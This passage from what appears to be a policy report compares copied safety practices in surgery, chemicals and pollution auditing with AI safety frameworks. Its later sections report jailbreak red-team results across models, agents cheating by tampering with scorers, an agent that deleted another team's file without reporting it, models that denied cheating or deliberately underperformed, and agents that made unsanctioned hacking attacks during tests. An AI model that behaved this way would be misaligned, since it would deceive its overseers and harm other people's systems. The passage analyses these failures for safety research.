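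The pilot may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and its staff knew that researchers were watching. A randomized trial later addressed part of this objection. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist in random order to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths across the two hospitals was not significant.

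The checklist probably works when a team uses it properly. In other studies that found large benefits, hospitals had combined it with extensive team training or a much longer set of checks. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada disputed the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods, and worried that the study would do patients a disservice.

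Urbach and colleagues also found that hospitals that started using the checklist early, and so were perhaps more enthusiastic, did no better than the rest. This differs from the result of the quality management study, but Ontario's hospitals all started within about two years, more than a third of them in a single month, so few had much chance to adapt the checklist before the reporting rule arrived.

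### Environmental certificates

ISO 14001 is an environmental standard built on the same model as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limits on pollution, but it has required outside audits for certification from the start. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They thought the audits were just enough to keep companies from neglecting the standard.

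Later results on Responsible Care make that explanation less convincing, because audits made no measurable difference to that program. Companies that chose ISO 14001 early may have been more committed to reducing pollution than companies that had to accept certification to stay in their trade association. Potoski and Prakash tried to adjust for such differences, but no one has assigned certificates at random.

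Certified plants also vary widely. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that among plants certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than those that implemented it poorly. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell the two groups apart.

### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. The state already required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many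 of the false readings were just below the limit.

The researchers changed the audit rules for two years at a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them also worked under the old rules at the same time and continued to report falsely there, so the rules mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

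The plants under the new rules then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Their managers presumably expected the state regulator, which could close a plant, to act on honest reports. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements had the largest effect.

Government inspectors can also improve safety without private auditors. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in hazardous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The inspected employers later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign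 that inspections reduced employment or sales.

These two experiments are stronger evidence than the studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001 because the stricter checks were assigned at random. But they concern legal duties rather than voluntary practices. The closest voluntary example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant owners set up to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

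### How far these lessons apply to AI

Copied practices reduced harm most reliably where the adopter also gained from the reduction, as chemical companies did from having fewer accidents. The same is probably true of AI. A developer whose chatbot leaks customers' data will lose business, so it has reason to take a shared practice against leaks seriously. But if a customer uses its model to help make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, as with pollution. A law that made developers liable for more of that harm would give them more reason to prevent it.

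Ontario's experience is a reason to be wary of treating completed procedures as evidence of safety. Testers who give an AI model too little time or poor tools can finish every test in a safety framework and still miss a dangerous ability. AI testing may be more prone to this problem than surgery, because developers have to keep redesigning their tests as models improve, while surgical teams use much the same checklist for years.

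Organizations that buy AI can learn from the hospitals that adapted quality management to their own needs. An insurer, for example, would do better to start from the mistakes its own claims system makes than from a competitor's policy. This applies less well to the developers of the most capable models, because outsiders can compare developers only if they run similar tests. Those developers could agree on a common set of tests and still adapt their safeguards to their own models.

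Gujarat's payment rules would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Under the White House Accord, companies will instead hire their own auditors. Auditors of well-known AI companies may be more honest than Gujarat's were, since they have more of a reputation to lose, but they have few potential clients, so losing one would hurt their business. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in India, because few people can test the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked for the companies that make the models.

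AI developers share only some of the conditions that the nuclear industry had. Like the owners of nuclear plants, the leading developers are few enough to watch each other closely. But they compete fiercely, whereas regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an operator could tell the others about a safety problem without losing customers to them. Nuclear plants also need a licence to operate, while American developers don't need one to train a model. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members with the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups. The fines in California and New York are a much weaker threat than the shutdown a nuclear operator could face.

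Measurement is the hardest part to carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors could put a probe in a chimney, and anyone could check their honesty by repeating the reading. AI auditors can measure some things almost as directly, such as how often a filter lets through requests for help with a weapon, but they can't yet measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Paying them from a central pool would make their reports more honest, but they still wouldn't know what to test to estimate that risk.

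## Whether AI safety practices reduce risk

An AI developer can keep every commitment in its safety framework and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody has measured the size of this gap between following safety practices and reducing risk. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks as uncertain.

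It is hard to tell whether AI companies' safety frameworks reduce risk, because most are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there is no standard outside audit. Companies have also been inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary promises. Risk managers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power work with numerical limits on risk. AI developers typically set no such limits, so outsiders have nothing comparable to check them against.

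*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from the same series, points out that developers also have no clear way to define an acceptable level of risk or to link a model's abilities to it. For example, if a laboratory trial showed that a model helps novices grow a virus faster, the developer could not estimate the risk without also knowing how many people want to attempt an attack and how many of them would have failed at that step without help.

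Testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests more often than they used to, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

None of this shows that the frameworks fail. Researchers can still answer the narrower question of whether a model's safeguards stop the dangerous requests its developer wants to stop.

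### Four frameworks, two sets of safeguards that held

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on leading models from four developers, all of which have frameworks that cover weapons and cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

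They tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. They ran every attack on a few requests first, then tried the successful ones on more, ending with 72 requests in each area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
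| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, and none worked on Claude or GPT. The grading probably didn't create this gap. Timm and colleagues used an AI model to score the answers, then checked 600 by hand and found that it had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of failed ones as successful, so the reported counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

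The results don't show that Claude and GPT are secure, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these can be more powerful. It also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some might have been useless to an attacker. The test measured how well the safeguards held, which is a more direct measure of risk than a published policy, but it didn't measure how many real attacks they prevented.

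All four developers have a framework, so having one can't explain the difference between them. The contents of the frameworks might explain some of it, since Anthropic and OpenAI also scored highest when Stelling and colleagues rated them. But with only four companies, that could easily be a coincidence, or the same companies may put more money into both their documents and their defences.

Progress was also uneven within a single company, xAI. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model was at least as easy to jailbreak as the old one. xAI's framework covers cyberattacks as well as biological weapons, so including a hazard in the framework was evidently not enough to make the newer model harder to jailbreak in that area.

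Newer results suggest a smaller gap, though on a different test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In tests from November 2026, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 44% against the OpenAI model and 72% against Google's. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may notice and block someone who keeps trying, so a safeguard's value depends partly on whether anyone is watching for repeated failures.

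### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan also tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

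GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same developer also differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the ranking of the best models is unreliable, but chance can't explain the difference between the best and the worst.

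A company's framework applies to all its most capable models, so it can't explain large differences between them. How the company trained each model probably matters more. Cheating is also largely outside the main dangers that the frameworks name. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's framework also covers misalignment, and xAI's covers loss of control. These are the listed risks closest to cheating, and Google's and xAI's models include the two that cheated most. But those sections are about models that could escape human control, and deleting a colleague's file falls far short of that. The cheating rates are therefore poor evidence about whether any framework works.

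They may still matter for the risks that frameworks do cover. Faisal reports that in Anthropic's research, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Cheating can also spoil the tests that developers use to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

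A hacking test will overstate the danger of a model that finds the answer without doing the hacking, and understate the danger of one that recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms. In either case, a developer could follow its safety framework exactly and choose the wrong safeguards.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to upset them. However, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and its results don't consistently favour one company. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. A buyer who chose a model by its cheating rate alone could therefore get one that is weaker in other ways.

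### Anthropic's filters against misuse

Anthropic's filters for requests about biological and similar weapons are the clearest case of a framework leading to a measurable improvement. Anthropic added them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to comply with its own policy.

*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked with the two companies to reduce the risks. By July 2026, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.8.

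FAR.AI did the testing both times, which makes the comparison more useful. But it doesn't say that it used the same attacks, and a developer that has worked with a tester for a year may be better prepared for that tester than for an unfamiliar one. xAI and Google may not have had that advantage. If they didn't, some of the gap in FAR.AI's results reflects which developers it had already helped. That part of the gap would still be a real improvement in safety, but a less general one.

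The time needed to defeat a model's safeguards is a more direct measure. For some models, it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). But Xander Davies's team at Britain's AI Security Institute eventually defeated the safeguards of every system it tested. The longer time will probably deter people acting on impulse and give developers more time to notice an attack, though a determined group could easily spend a day on one.

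Davies also reports that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to defeat, compared with ten minutes for safeguards against other harmful content. We would expect this difference if frameworks directed effort toward the hazards they name, since nearly all name biological weapons. But developers might have protected against biological weapons first even without the frameworks, because the possible harm is so great. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak (capability accounted for about 10% of the variation), so the protection seems to come from deliberate work rather than general progress in AI.

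Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement, starting with Anthropic's filters in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences two months later. A framework may have helped by forcing a decision before release and giving staff a reason to keep improving the filters. But Google and xAI had frameworks then too, and their models were still easy to jailbreak in July 2026, so copying a framework apparently did little unless the company also paid for the engineering.

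No study has measured whether the filters prevented any attacks. Any would-be attacker they turned away could have tried another company's model for $58. The benefit of one developer's safeguards therefore depends on how good other developers' safeguards are.

### When it helps to be different

Similar safety practices lead companies to make similar mistakes. Whether this increases risk depends on how many companies have to make a mistake before someone gets hurt.

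Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of missing a hazard. If their practices are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03% (0.2<sup>5</sup>), and the chance that at least one misses it is 67% (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). If their practices are identical, they all miss it or all find it, so the chance that all five miss it and the chance that at least one does are both 20%. The middle rows of the table assume that the developers share a single result in some cases and work independently in the rest.

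| How often the five share one result | All five miss the hazard | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.03% | 67% |
| One case in ten | 2% | 63% |
| Half of cases | 10% | 44% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

In every row, an average of one developer in five misses the hazard. If each developer's mistake harmed only its own customers, copying would not change the average harm, but the harm would occur all at once.

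Copying other developers' safety tests increases risk when one developer's discovery of a hazard could protect everyone. Suppose all five developers use a new training method that makes models more likely to deceive their testers. If one developer discovers this and publishes it, the other four can check their own models. If each set of tests has a one-in-five chance of missing the problem, five different sets would almost certainly find it, but five copies of the same set would still have a one-in-five chance of missing it. Copying even one result in ten would make it about 60 times more likely that everyone misses the hazard than if no results were copied.

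Copying other organizations' safeguards reduces risk when one failure harms everyone. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. If each set of safeguards has a 20% chance of being weak, an attacker who tries five models will find a weak one 67% of the time when their safeguards are independent, but only 20% of the time when they are identical. Even identical safeguards with a 50% chance of being weak would be better than the five independent sets. Copying tests has the opposite effect, because only one test needs to catch a hazard. Five independent tests that each miss one hazard in five would together miss about one in 3,000, and a single shared test would have to miss that few to do as well.

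This arithmetic supports using varied tests and a common minimum for safeguards. The industry currently seems closer to the opposite. Most frameworks focus on the same few dangers, so developers could easily overlook the same things, while the cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

Variety in testing is useful only if developers share what they find, because a finding kept inside one company protects only that company's users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

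OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta seem to have overlooked the same risk before the escapes they disclosed in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar accident in its own tests of hacking ability, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute said it had not told its models to avoid the internet.

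These organizations may have made the same mistake independently. Models had become much better at hacking, which could have made four separately designed tests inadequate at the same time. The institute's involvement is still notable, because a public body that checks developers' work should ideally have different weaknesses from theirs.

In the best-known case, an outsider raised the alarm. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later, Faisal reports. Other organizations disclosed incidents of their own soon after. The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, so that the model could not affect real systems, and found that it attempted unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. One detection seems to have helped the others, but only after the harm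 had begun.

### Different suppliers with similar errors

Organizations that buy AI from the same supplier can also make the same mistakes, even if they don't copy each other's policies. If ten insurers use one model to sort claims and the model misreads a certain kind of medical report, patients with that kind of report will have trouble with all ten. Buying from different suppliers may help less than buyers expect.

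Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

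Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, models from different suppliers will become less useful for checking each other as they improve.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so people answering independently might choose it too. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity.

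*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, has a similar weakness. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. But when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. A comparison with human forecasters would help show how much the models themselves contribute.

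Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with up to 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest for the same job. When 20 firms each used a model picked at random from the available ones, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That figure would be 0.3% if every firm chose applicants at random, and 75% if all the firms used the same model, because they would all interview the same people.

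Some of those rejections are correct, since twenty perfect recruiters would also agree on whom to interview and reject the same 75%. But the models may share an error, such as undervaluing an unfamiliar qualification, and then they would all reject the same capable applicant. An employer could guard against this better by having a person review some of the rejected applications than by buying a second model.

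The same concern applies to safety testing, since developers and researchers often use one AI model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. FAR.AI graded its tests with an OpenAI model, and one of the two models that passed was from OpenAI. The choice of grader probably didn't decide the outcome, since Claude also passed and people checked the grading by hand, including 100 answers from an earlier OpenAI model. But a developer that relies on its own models to find flaws in each other has a weaker check than it may realize.

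Attackers also benefit from shared weaknesses. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of the attacks that worked on one model in Gray Swan's public competitions also worked on others. Developers are therefore neither fully independent nor identical. The figures from Kim and colleagues can't show which row of the table is closest to reality, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

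### A minimum standard built from competitors' defences

FAR.AI has proposed that developers copy more of each other's safeguards. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards calls for models to withstand common, easily available attacks in the areas FAR.AI tested. Developers can meet it with defences that several companies already use and have publicly described, such as separate filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check a model's reasoning.

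Companies that copy layered defences have better evidence than most developers had when they adopted their safety frameworks. In a test by Timm and colleagues, models with layered defences held up where others failed. But the test compared whole models and did not remove one defence at a time, so a company that copies all the layers may be using some that add nothing.

The standard specifies which attacks a model must resist and lets each developer choose how. This approach works well when the weakest model determines the risk, because it raises the minimum level of protection without requiring everyone to use the same filter. If all developers used the same filter, an attack that defeated it would work on every model, and after one company fixed the flaw, the attacker could still move to another company's model.

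Outsiders can also test whether a developer meets the standard, which they can't do with a promise to manage risk responsibly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet it. xAI and Google would then have a commercial reason to improve their safeguards, and developers could no longer look responsible just by publishing a policy.

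Developers could still try to pass the test without making their models much safer, for example by blocking the attacks on the list but not slightly different ones. FAR.AI makes this harder by drawing its attacks from over 100 million possible combinations, and it plans to update the standard as attackers learn. It also warns that passing the test doesn't make a model secure.

FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't penalize a model for refusing every question about biology, so a model could pass while being useless to doctors and researchers. In December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that does penalize this, since it rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing similar harmful ones. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and others, according to *Toward a safer future* (2026). Some of these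 companies also build models, so they have an interest in which risks count, but the index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, which leaves less room to skew the rules in their favour.

A common minimum standard protects people only if it covers every model an attacker could use. FAR.AI obtained the sample answers for its grading guide from a jailbroken model made by DeepSeek, a company with no published safety framework. Davies found that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Users of these open models can modify them and run them without the developer's filters, and Bengio and colleagues say there are fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard them.
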